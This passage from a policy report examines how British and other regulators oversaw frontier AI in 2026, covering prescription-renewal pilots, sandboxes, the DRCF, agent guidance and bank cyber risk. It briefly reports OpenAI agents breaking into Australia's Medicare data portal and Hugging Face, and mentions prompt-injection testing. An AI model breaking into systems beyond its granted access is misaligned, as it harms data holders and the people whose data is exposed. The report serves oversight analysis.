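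| How often the mistake happens | First 100 (Nolla) | First 250 (Doctronic, per group) | First 500 (Nolla) | First 1,250 (Doctronic, per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 63% | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Once in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| Once in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

The reviews are good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones. Within the first 100 cases, reviewers would almost certainly find a fault that occurs once in 20. By the 3/n rule, a physician would have to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 1,000.

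Checking a weekly sample is a slow way to find rare mistakes. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. The physician would need about 35 weeks to have an even chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions. By then, the AI would have written about 7,000 prescriptions and made about seven such mistakes. Reviewing after the fact also protects only later patients, since the patient who received the wrong prescription already has the medicine.

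These figures assume that the physician spots every mistake. If she spots 70%, the chance of finding a one-in-1,000 mistake in 500 cases falls from 39% to about 30%. Some mistakes may be invisible however many cases she checks. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, noted that there is no public evidence that Doctronic's system can access patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient's kidneys have worsened since her last prescription, and neither she nor the pill bottle reveals it, a reviewer who sees only what the AI collected would approve the renewal too.

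The harm from a rare mistake depends on the drug. An unsuitable acne cream usually means irritated skin and a wasted month, so Nolla's stages may be reasonable. Doctronic's list includes drugs for heart failure and thyroid disease, some of which need regular blood tests.

The results so far suggest that disagreements are not that rare. Patients made 2,317 requests to Doctronic between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That would be about one in 180 even if the physicians had reviewed all 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, which is compatible with these figures because a doubtful renewal often does no harm. But the state body with real power to change the pilot has been relying on ten volunteer clinicians for the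 medical judgement in its checks.

The staged design is still better than anything in the FCA's early sandbox, which set no such thresholds across its tests. It gives the regulator a stopping point and a reason to track results. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy quoted by Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, called the safeguards meaningful. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. They could both be right, because the reviews would stop a bad product quickly but provide little information about a fairly good one.

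### The application and the model

Most of these schemes examine an application, while the model beneath it may belong to a developer outside the scheme. In the Norwegian university's project, for example, the university can decide who uses Copilot and which documents it can search, but Microsoft and its suppliers control the model. In Utah, Doctronic is the only company party to its agreement, so if it rents any of its models, the state has no contract with the developer.

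This does not apply to every product. Some firms in the FCA's second cohort are testing small language models, which firms can often run and alter on their own computers, and a device maker in the Airlock may have trained its own model. In those cases the regulator can ask the participant about the model, and the participant should know the answer.

Testing the application is also the right approach for many purposes. A patient could get the wrong drug because of a fault in the model or in Doctronic's rules for when to call a doctor, and a test of the whole system would count the mistake either way. Testing only the model could miss faults in how a firm has set it up.

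If a bank's agent gives bad advice about debt in a sandbox test, the FCA can make the bank fix the agent's instructions or withdraw the product. But the FCA cannot tell from that test whether other firms using the same model have the same problem, or whether the developer could remove it. Good behaviour in one narrow use also doesn't show what the model can do elsewhere. For example, a successful acne pilot would be no evidence on whether the model could help someone attack a computer network.

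Regulators could learn more from the tests they already run. At least 15 firms are in the FCA's Live Testing, and several probably use models from the same few developers, so the FCA could compare faults across firms and see which ones recur in products built on the same model. It would need a common format for recording faults and a record of which model version each firm used. The FCA could then take specific findings to the developer, even without any power over that company. The EU's AI Office is better placed, because it could run a sandbox and also has powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

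### When the model changes

A test of one version of a model may also be a poor guide to the next. The MHRA acknowledged something close to this in 2025, when it described the Airlock's tests as a snapshot of the validation that manufacturers would continue. The problem is worse when a developer can replace the model during the test, and the second cohort of Live Testing runs for about eight months, which may be long enough for that to happen.

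Suppose that Nolla changed its model after the 300th prescription in Utah's staged review and the count did not restart. By the 500th, physicians would have reviewed only 200 prescriptions from the new version. Those would have an 18% chance of including a one-in-1,000 mistake, compared with 39% for a full 500. If the change came after the 500th, the new version would never go through the closer reviews. Restarting the count at each update would fix this, but it would take more of physicians' time, which might tempt a company to put off updates that made its system safer.

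Under Doctronic's agreement, the state must approve changes to the company's proposal in writing. But the company does not have to include a change of model in its monthly reports, although the office can ask for any other relevant information. Adding that requirement would be simple.

Software has an advantage over medicines here because a company can replay old cases. Nolla could keep its 500 reviewed cases, with the patients' consent, and run them through the new version before releasing it. If the answers differed in 15 cases, a physician would need to look at only those 15. This would take little work and catch many changes for the worse. It would miss new mistakes that none of the 500 cases triggered, so the company would also need to add deliberately difficult cases.

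The Airlock's second phase recommended guidance on predetermined change control plans, a more formal version of the same idea. In such a plan, a manufacturer sets out which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The regulator judges the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new approval each time. This suits a company that controls its own model, but a company that rents one cannot set out the developer's future changes. It can promise only to test each new version, and, like the bank with its agent, it needs the developer's cooperation to do so in time.

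## Joint forums: what the DRCF adds

The FCA can look for faults that recur among the banks in its AI trials. But the model behind a bank's chatbot may also run a shopping assistant or a social network feature, which other regulators oversee. A fault in that model can look like one firm's mistake, and regulators may recognise it more easily if they compare cases across sectors. Britain's main forum for sharing such information is the DRCF, which brings together the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom. It needs no Act of Parliament and presumably costs far less than a new regulator, so if it can build technical depth, the case for anything more ambitious is weaker.

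### What a forum can and cannot do

A forum can let its members share specialists. If each of the four regulators needs someone who can attack an AI agent as a fraudster would, but has only three months of such work a year, they could justify a full-time post only by sharing it. They can also share tools, since a collection of hostile test messages takes about as much work to write for one regulator as for four. In cases like these, pooling gives members skills that none of them would otherwise have had. It works less well when all four need the specialist in the same week, which is likely whenever a developer launches a product that all of them regulate.

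Members can also settle overlaps between their remits. An AI shopping assistant could raise questions of data protection for the ICO, payments for the FCA, online safety for Ofcom and consumer law for the CMA. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, takes a similar example from the DRCF's own research. The four can agree which should lead and avoid giving the shop contradictory answers. They can also commission one study of a new risk instead of four. A joint warning to a large company probably carries more weight than separate ones.

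The DRCF has no powers of its own. Its *Call for Views* on AI agents states that it is "not a standalone legal entity", and its *Untangling the regulatory landscape* (2025) describes its role as supportive and "non-enforcement". The DRCF therefore cannot demand documents from a developer, fine a deployer or order its members to resolve a disagreement.

A forum can at most help its members use the powers they already have. For example, the ICO's new power to compel technical audits would be more useful if Ofcom's specialists helped it read the reports. But the law restricts how far regulators can share confidential information they obtain from firms, which limits even this kind of help.

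In December 2021, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed putting the DRCF on a statutory footing. A statute could require the members to cooperate and share information, and give someone the authority to settle their disagreements. The government left the forum voluntary, and the DRCF still described itself as non-statutory in its 2025/26 workplan. This is a reasonable choice, since a voluntary forum can change its plans quickly and each regulator stays answerable for its own decisions, but it makes cooperation depend on four chief executives continuing to find it worthwhile. A statute would not have solved the regulators' lack of access to developers either, unless Parliament had added a power over developers.

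Membership also limits the DRCF, which includes only four of the thirteen regulators that published AI strategies in 2024. The Bank of England, the MHRA and the EHRC are not members, so the DRCF could discuss a fault in a model that banks, hospitals and employers all use without the regulators of hospitals or workplaces present.

### Research on audits and agents

The DRCF's main goals include building collective expertise, making regulation coherent and working together on shared problems. In 2022 it published research that distinguished three kinds of algorithm audit. A governance audit checks whether a firm followed the right procedures, an empirical audit measures an algorithm's effects from its inputs and outputs, and a technical audit examines the data and code themselves. Ordinary supervisors can manage the first and, with some statistical help, much of the second, but few regulators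 could carry out the third on a frontier model. Research like this gives the four bodies a common vocabulary, but it doesn't train anyone to do the audits.

The most direct evidence that the DRCF's members share skills concerns their own use of AI. In June 2026, the DRCF (2026) published insights from sessions where its members compared how they were adopting generative AI. The sessions covered governance, staff capability and ways to identify harmful online design, according to SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026). Harmful design, such as a website that makes a subscription hard to cancel, could concern several members, so a tool that one of them builds to detect it could save the others a good deal of work. The sessions seem a sensible use of a forum, though they spread only knowledge that some members already had.

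The DRCF's main work on frontier AI has been about agents. The regulators published *The future of Agentic AI*, a paper meant to inform debate, held industry roundtables and asked for written views from developers, deployers, lawyers, academics and campaigners. According to the law firm Wiggin, they concluded, among other things, that firms were developing agents faster than anyone could check them. The DRCF suggested that firms release new capabilities in stages and monitor each in real time. This is a good idea, but the DRCF's members have little power to make firms do it, though the FCA can hold back a product that needs its authorisation.

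The regulators learned from the exercise what firms found difficult. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported that firms asked for coordination between regulators and for outcome-based rules matched to an agent's level of autonomy. Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, said she wanted policymaking to be "informed and supported by industry feedback". In a comment that the DRCF published with its findings, Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, praised the DRCF for the chance to "help shape the future of the UK's digital economy". A company has good reason to welcome that chance, but it carries a risk of cognitive capture for the regulators.

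Individual DRCF members were responsible for the next steps. The law firm Ashurst listed a code of practice from the ICO, more live testing at the FCA, a new AI strategy from Ofcom and guidance that the CMA had already published.

### The AI and Digital Hub

The DRCF's best-documented attempt to pool expertise was the AI and Digital Hub, a joint advice desk that ran for a year from April 2024. A firm could apply if its product used AI or digital technology, was new, offered some public benefit and raised questions for at least two of the four regulators. Policy and legal specialists from each regulator formed a project group. One regulator led each reply, and every regulator involved had to approve it. The advice was free, but it was informal and did not bind the regulators, so a firm could not rely on it as it could on individual guidance in the FCA's sandbox.

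The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the regulators received 30 applications, gave nine organisations full answers and helped another eleven in part. The other ten did not meet the criteria or dropped out for reasons such as not replying. The regulators also published eight anonymised case studies. They had aimed to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applicants waited between 93 and 169 days.

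Jones (2025) wrote in *Regulation isn't a roadblock* that most of the businesses were at the idea or early development stage. She also wrote that the Hub had helped 20 businesses launch products quickly, which is hard to reconcile with how early most of them were and how long they waited. Their stage also limited what the regulators could learn, because a firm with only an idea has no error rates or customer complaints to show, so officials mostly saw plans.

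The case study titles listed in Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* suggest that the questions covered age checks, advertising of financial products, data protection in online health forums, and requests to move personal data between services, among other topics. All are about how the law or the regulators' expectations apply to a business. The case closest to that of the bank renting a frontier model is about managing defects in third-party software.

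The regulators said the delays arose because some of their own policies were unfinished, firms were hard to schedule, and many applicants did not know enough law to ask a clear question. The regulators also had different sign-off procedures and appetites for risk. Requiring unanimity slows advice even when each regulator is fairly efficient. If each of four regulators independently signed off on time in 80% of cases, all four would do so in only about 41% (0.8⁴). The group found that it could consolidate its advice faster by sharing rough drafts earlier, since disagreements then surfaced sooner.

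Regulators in different countries have had even more trouble acting together. The Global Financial Innovation Network, which the FCA and other financial regulators launched in 2019, invited firms to test a product in several countries at once. It received 38 applications and accepted nine, but only two firms (5% of applicants) went on to test. A cross-border test has to satisfy each country's regulator under that country's own law, whereas the Hub asked four regulators in one country to agree on advice. This suggests that pooling gets harder as regulators move from giving advice to granting permission, which is where a joint scheme would teach them the most.

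### What the Hub cost

The DRCF's *Preparing for launch* (2024) describes the Hub as government-funded. The accounts in the regulators' later review show that it cost £256,009 to set up and £1,013,239 to run, a total of £1,269,248. Staff accounted for £803,498 of the running costs, and the rest went on marketing, videos, the website, events and an evaluation.

| What is counted | Cost | Per organisation helped (20) | Per full answer (9) |
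|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including set-up | £1,269,248 | £63,500 | £141,000 |
| Running costs only | £1,013,239 | £50,700 | £112,600 |
| Staff costs while running | £803,498 | £40,200 | £89,300 |

The last column overstates the cost, because some of the money went on the eleven partial answers. Pilots also cost more per case than established services, and a permanent Hub would not have to pay for its set-up again. Still, £40,200 in staff costs for each organisation is a lot for informal advice. A small firm could buy a good deal of legal help for that sum, though no law firm could tell it what the four regulators thought.

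The Hub reached far fewer firms than other advice desks, such as the Dutch financial regulators' hub, despite a marketing campaign that drew 3.1 million views on LinkedIn. It was bound to be smaller because it only took questions that involved at least two regulators. But it gave up most of the breadth of an advice desk without gaining the detailed evidence that a live test provides.

Whether the money was well spent therefore depends on the value of the case studies to other firms and on what the regulators learned.

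### What the evaluation measured

The DRCF commissioned an independent evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES), a consultancy. The evaluation used interviews, documents and feedback from those involved. Firms reported that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and had saved time and money. One shifted its strategy towards the UK, and another thought the advice had given it a competitive edge. These are firms' own accounts, with no comparison group, and because the advice was free, firms had little reason to criticise anything except the wait.

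There is less evidence of what regulators gained. According to the DRCF, the Hub improved its members' understanding of new technology, including uses of AI, and of the health and financial sectors. CSES found that regulators had gained experience in giving informal advice and more confidence in each other. But the DRCF's review doesn't identify any rule that changed because of a case, any test that staff can now run or any harm that anyone spotted sooner. It also doesn't report any measure of what staff knew before and after. Of the signs of lasting learning to look for in a sandbox, the Hub clearly produced only one, the findings published in its case studies.

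The clearest lesson for the regulators was how to work together. The project group had to reconcile four legal positions in one text, which probably taught its members where data protection, consumer and financial law diverge, something no single regulator could have taught them. The regulators acknowledged that their answers were not yet fully cohesive.

One official said the Hub had helped regulators see themselves "not just as enforcers, but as enablers". The DRCF presented this as a benefit, and it may be one for firms. Critics who fear that helping firms turns regulators into their cheerleaders would see it as a warning.

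CSES recommended continuing the Hub at a modestly larger scale and adding services such as short projects on a single theme. The DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub on the day it published its review, with agentic AI as the first theme. There, the regulators study one technology with many firms instead of answering one firm's question at a time. This should teach them more per pound spent, and the findings on agents came partly from the thematic hub.

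### The warnings on personal AI agents

In late 2026 the regulators focused more directly on oversight. Personal AI agents act for consumers, for example by comparing prices, booking a table or chasing a refund. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, set out how existing law applies to these agents, what each of the four regulators was already doing and how they would keep working together. Their position was that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026).

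In January, Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, reminded regulators that economic growth was a top government priority and asked them to keep up the momentum. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter from the four regulators to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the Minister for AI. The regulators wrote that some firms had approached them early and constructively, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

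The regulators' expectations of firms were fairly specific. As KBY Technologies summarised them from two published accounts, a firm should:

- meet its legal obligations before launch, which includes checking whether it needs authorisation
- guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations
- leave users in control and make sure they understand the risks
- avoid weakening the systems that the agent connects to, such as a bank's
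- assess changes to the product against the same requirements, and keep talking to regulators after launch.

Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep their duties to customers who act through an agent. The expectation about changes matters most for frontier AI because it applies when a developer updates a model after regulators have looked at the product.

The regulators committed to much less. They promised not to hesitate to use their powers and to continue their joint work, which they would presumably have done anyway. KBY Technologies noted that the letter, as reported, contained no new rule. In these accounts, the four did not commit to testing an agent, sharing testers or reporting back by a certain date. They also did not ask ministers for a new power, as far as the accounts show, though writing to them was a good opportunity to say if they needed one.

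Loosemore, who helped to set up the Government Digital Service, welcomed the letter but said it was mainly about consumers. He knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. He argued that rules for benefits or hospital appointments should not simply follow those that emerge for shopping. Such a gap is likely because none of the DRCF's four regulators has public services as its main job.

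### Muse

The letter was soon tested when Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched its personal agent Muse in Britain that month. The regulators dealt with Muse separately. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said the ICO had made Meta's responsibilities under data protection law clear before launch. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting so that the ICO could examine the technology and users' experience as the product developed. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reported that Meta also revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA. The CMA did not say which clauses had changed, so other developers cannot learn from the case which terms to avoid.

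The FCA published its own expectations on a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It was most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA also warned that a product might need no authorisation at launch but later become one that does.

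These are real results, and they came within weeks of the joint statement. It is hard to say how much the forum contributed, because the ICO was talking to Meta before the launch. Common positions may have made it harder for Meta to give the regulators different answers. But the leverage came from the members' own legal powers, under consumer law for the CMA and data protection law for the ICO. The scheme that gives the best view of the technology exists because Meta agreed to it. The ICO will receive the reports, and how much the other three members learn will depend on what it can pass on.

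### Whether pooling creates depth

The DRCF's record suggests that when regulators pool their expertise, they learn new things about where their laws meet but mostly just share the technical knowledge they already have. The Hub's project group consisted of policy and legal specialists. Such specialists can work out together how their laws interact, even if none of them knew this alone, but combining their knowledge won't enable them to test a model if none of them already knows how.

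Sharing existing skills still has some value, particularly for members with less technical expertise. If Ofcom's engineers explain to CMA staff how attackers hide instructions in a web page, the CMA can ask better questions the next day. But helping another regulator takes Ofcom's engineers away from their own work on online safety, and the regulator that invested most in staff gives up the most time.

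The DRCF could create technical depth if its members used it to fund work that none of them would pay for alone. The £803,498 spent on the Hub's staff would have covered about seven specialist testers for a year at one and a half times the FCA's average pay, excluding pensions and computers. They could have tried to make Muse leak personal data, recommend a fraudulent shop or obey instructions hidden in a message, and reported each fault to whichever regulator had the power to act on it. They could also have repeated the tests after every update. Without Meta's consent, however, they could have tested only the public version, and only after its release.

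## How sector regulators dealt with frontier AI in 2026

Britain's financial regulators are a favourable test of sector oversight. They have more money and specialists than most regulators, long experience of supervising technology in banks, and a possible route to legal power over suppliers. In 2026 MPs strongly criticised them, and they then had to deal with an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Later that year it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike Medicare, which has its own regulators, Hugging Face is not part of any regulated sector.

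### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach to AI, which more than 75% of UK financial firms were using by then. The committee thought the regulators were doing too little to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

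The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems. It gave the FCA until the end of 2026 to publish guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. It also told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date. A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, and designation puts it under the regulators' direct oversight. The scheme had existed for over a year without any designations, and the MPs did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow.

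The committee published the replies on 16 April. The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label, Wiles (2026) reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*. The Bank gave the fullest defence. Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, pointed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing model risk, which cover AI along with other models, and to the inclusion of AI in its supervisory priorities for 2026. Breeden also described a consortium with firms that was studying the industry's dependence on a few model providers. A separate taskforce of firms and public authorities had agreed how a bank and its AI supplier should divide responsibility for security, and had written two scenarios of AI-assisted attacks for firms to practise on.

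The Bank had clearly been paying attention, but most of what Breeden listed was surveys, roundtables, principles and working groups. She gave no example of a firm that had to change or withdraw an AI system. Such cases may exist without being public, because supervisors keep their dealings with individual firms confidential. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the MPs were right, which is a drawback of supervising mainly through private conversation.

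The Bank had also warned the government that voluntary monitoring of AI was not frequent or systematic enough, according to Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting*, and ministers were considering standardised tests for the AI models that all UK banks use. Such tests would probably require technical specialists, and the Bank employs few of them.

The table sets the committee's main recommendations against the replies and later events.

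| What the committee wanted | Reply in April | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific stress tests | The Bank agreed that such exercises were useful and was adding AI scenarios to its existing tests | In July the Bank was still working AI scenarios into its tests, including system-wide cyber stress tests |
| FCA guidance by the end of 2026 | The FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how existing rules apply | The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October |
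| Major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026 | The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected its first decisions that year | The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July and five other suppliers in November, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic |

On stress tests, the Bank was doing some technical work that an AI laboratory would be unlikely to do for it. If many funds traded with similar AI agents, the agents might all sell when prices fell and deepen the fall. Breeden said the Bank was working with authorities abroad to simulate when this would happen and to study how the goals given to the agents might prevent it.

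The Bank was calm about timing because it had evidence that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system. Its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors such risks, warned in April that this could change quickly and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Albu reported that by November the FCA was describing firms across the industry as moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them. Regulators that wait for adoption before acting may therefore have only months to respond.

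### The FCA's guidance

The FCA reopened its AI Input Zone on 14 May to collect views on good and poor uses of AI, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026). In July it published a review of AI in retail finance (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). The guidance followed on 19 October, more than two months before the committee's deadline.

The guidance gives firms examples to help them apply the existing rules, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA drew the examples from supervision and from contact with industry, including AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. This is one of the better signs that the FCA learns from its AI schemes, because firms that never took part can now read some of the lessons. The evidence would be stronger if the FCA said which lessons came from the tests and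 which it would have learned from ordinary supervision.

The FCA had also found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and lawyers expected it to respond with tougher supervision and enforcement, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. It is hard to know how bad that is without knowing how many firms the FCA examined. Still, the FCA found these failings with its existing staff, which supports the view that supervisors can spot poor management of AI without testing the models themselves. The FCA had enough skill and power for this part of the work, and in January it had mainly lacked published expectations.

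### Power over suppliers

The critical third parties scheme is the nearest thing British financial regulators have to power over an AI developer. Parliament created it in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the regulators published their final rules for it in November 2024. The Treasury's first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing.

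The Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) jointly oversee the designated suppliers. They can gather information, assess how well a supplier would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. No other British sector regulator discussed here has powers quite like these. They apply to some of the world's largest technology companies, but cover only the systemic services that a supplier provides to finance.

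On 17 November the Treasury added five firms to its list of critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment software, market data and payment technology. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the government expects the number of designated firms to stay small. The Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said ministers might need to designate specific AI firms as the use of AI grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

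OpenAI is not on the list, although many financial firms use its models. The test for designation is whether a supplier's failure could threaten financial stability or confidence, and wide use alone does not meet it. The designated cloud companies also rent out frontier models, including models from other developers. If the Treasury counts that service as systemic, regulators may already have a say over the service many banks use to access these models.

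Even so, the scheme would miss some of the risks of frontier AI, because it exists to manage the risk that a service fails or is disrupted. A model that runs without interruption but gives thousands of customers the same bad advice has not failed in the ordinary sense, and a developer's tests for dangerous abilities have little to do with whether its service stays online. Designating OpenAI or Anthropic would help most with the risk of many banks failing together, somewhat with getting notice of model changes, and hardly at all with judging whether a model is dangerous in itself.

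In this case Parliament had already granted the power, but regulators were waiting for a minister to use it. A sector regulator's reach can depend on a government department with other priorities. The MPs could suggest only that the Financial Policy Committee press the Treasury with formal recommendations.

### Claude Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, six days after Breeden signed her letter. The model could understand and modify existing software, which made it good at finding weaknesses in it. Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

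The expertise to assess Claude Mythos Preview came from outside the financial regulators, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported further gains on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles, and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI had been building such tests since 2023, and a financial regulator starting from nothing in April could not have produced a comparable result in time to be useful.

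The regulators moved fast once they knew. By 12 April the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and were preparing to brief banks, insurers and exchanges, according to Reuters (2026). They could work through an existing body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together these authorities, the trade body UK Finance, eight of the largest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers (Computing, *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*). The Bank put Anthropic's Mythos on the agenda of the group's next meeting (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks*, 2026).

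On 22 April CMORG announced that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Wall Street banks had begun testing Mythos on their own systems by 13 April, but British banks still had no access on 29 May, so it is hard to see how anyone could have been sure. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up" with the US administration (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026)). CMORG's confidence must have rested on the banks' general defences. The Bank and the banks' own trade body chair the group together, which is useful for passing on warnings but less suited to judging whether the banks are ready.

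The authorities' main public response was a joint statement on 15 May. The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury warned that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do in cyber security, and did it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They thought firms should be taking steps in five areas:

- Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set strategy, and should spend accordingly, especially where old systems no longer get security updates.
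- Firms should find, rank and fix weaknesses faster and in greater numbers, using automation where appropriate.
- They should know which outside software and services their networks rely on, including open-source software, and be ready to fix flaws that others find in it.
- They should limit what an attacker could reach and consider AI-enabled defences.
- They should be able to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly.

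The statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", according to a note beneath it. This was possible because existing rules already required firms to plan for serious disruption, whatever its cause. In *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie still read the statement as a clear signal that supervisors would judge firms' controls against a more dangerous environment. Baker McKenzie could not tell whether the advice on AI-enabled defences was meant for every financial company or only for those that use frontier AI, and suggested that clients write down their reasons either way. General rules let a regulator respond within weeks, but they leave firms to work out details such as whom the advice covers.

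By July the Bank was more worried than CMORG had sounded in April. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, told the Treasury Committee's chair that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a similar leap in ability, and that experts thought such models would spread, including as open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. He also warned that even if no criminal used these models, they would find so many flaws that banks and their suppliers would have to change their software much more often, and each change can go wrong.

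If each software fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, a bank that installs 100 fixes a year has about a 10% chance of at least one outage, and a bank that installs 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Testing each fix more carefully would lower the risk, but it could also give attackers more time to exploit the unfixed flaws. Since many banks rely on the same suppliers, one bad fix could affect several of them at once.

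The Bank's response drew on its knowledge of the financial sector. It was considering whether firms should be able to rebuild essential systems from scratch in an isolated environment, and whether the industry needed a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum level of service when a bank's own systems were down. It also expected future stress tests to put more weight on disruption at several firms at once. The Bank didn't need to test AI models itself to do this work, but it depended on AISI and the NCSC to describe the threat accurately.

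When Hillier asked who was in charge, Bailey answered that cyber resilience was a responsibility shared by the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, with support from the NCSC and AISI. This arrangement worked in April and May, when the task was to warn firms, but it might work less well during an attack, when somebody has to decide within hours.

The Bank was less short of money than most regulators, but it still had to choose where to put its staff. At the Treasury Committee's session of 14 July (*Oral evidence*, 2026), an MP asked about the drop in staff working on climate risk. Bailey replied that the Bank had to match its resources to the relative risks, and that AI "has come up the league table very rapidly". A regulator with fewer staff to move would have had to cut more basic work.

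Overall, the financial regulators handled Mythos well. They borrowed the expertise they lacked and passed the warning to the right people, but they couldn't get British banks access to the model. They had no power to require it, and the obstacle was apparently in Washington. Bailey accepted that some restriction was sensible because the model could help attackers, and he called for more international cooperation through bodies such as the G7. Cooperation may well be the only remedy, because no British regulator of any kind could have ordered the American government to allow access.

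### The Medicare breach

Bailey argued in his July letter that success in simulations did not prove that models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. The month before, an OpenAI agent had breached the Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

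Australia had made much the same choice as Britain. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, and moved away from an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Under those laws, the government bodies that hold Medicare data must protect it. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, must keep personal information secure under the Privacy Act, which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces.

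The Privacy Act also requires organisations to report data breaches. An organisation that suspects a breach has 30 days to assess it. If personal information has been exposed and serious harm is likely, it must tell the commissioner and the people affected. This is reasonable for ordinary hacking, where the hacker won't come forward and only the victim can report the breach. It works badly when a well-known company's software causes the breach, because the company may have records of what its agent did while the victim has noticed nothing. The reporting duty falls on whoever held the data, so the Act gave OpenAI no clear obligation to tell the Australian government what its agent had done.

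The threshold of serious harm is another problem. If the direct effects were as minor as the prime minister said, the breach might not have qualified for a report even if officials had spotted it at once. The threshold makes sense for a privacy regulator, which could otherwise miss important reports among many trivial ones. But anyone overseeing AI agents would also want to hear about a harmless break-in, because the next one might cause harm.

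A health regulator's knowledge of medicines, devices and the conduct of doctors would have been of little use here, since the agent was none of these. The government mainly lacked the legal power to make the developer report promptly, and so lacked access to the developer's account of events. It may also have lacked skill, since the people running the portal apparently did not raise the alarm themselves, though an intruder of this kind may be hard for any agency to detect. The reports contain no evidence that a lack of money was a factor.

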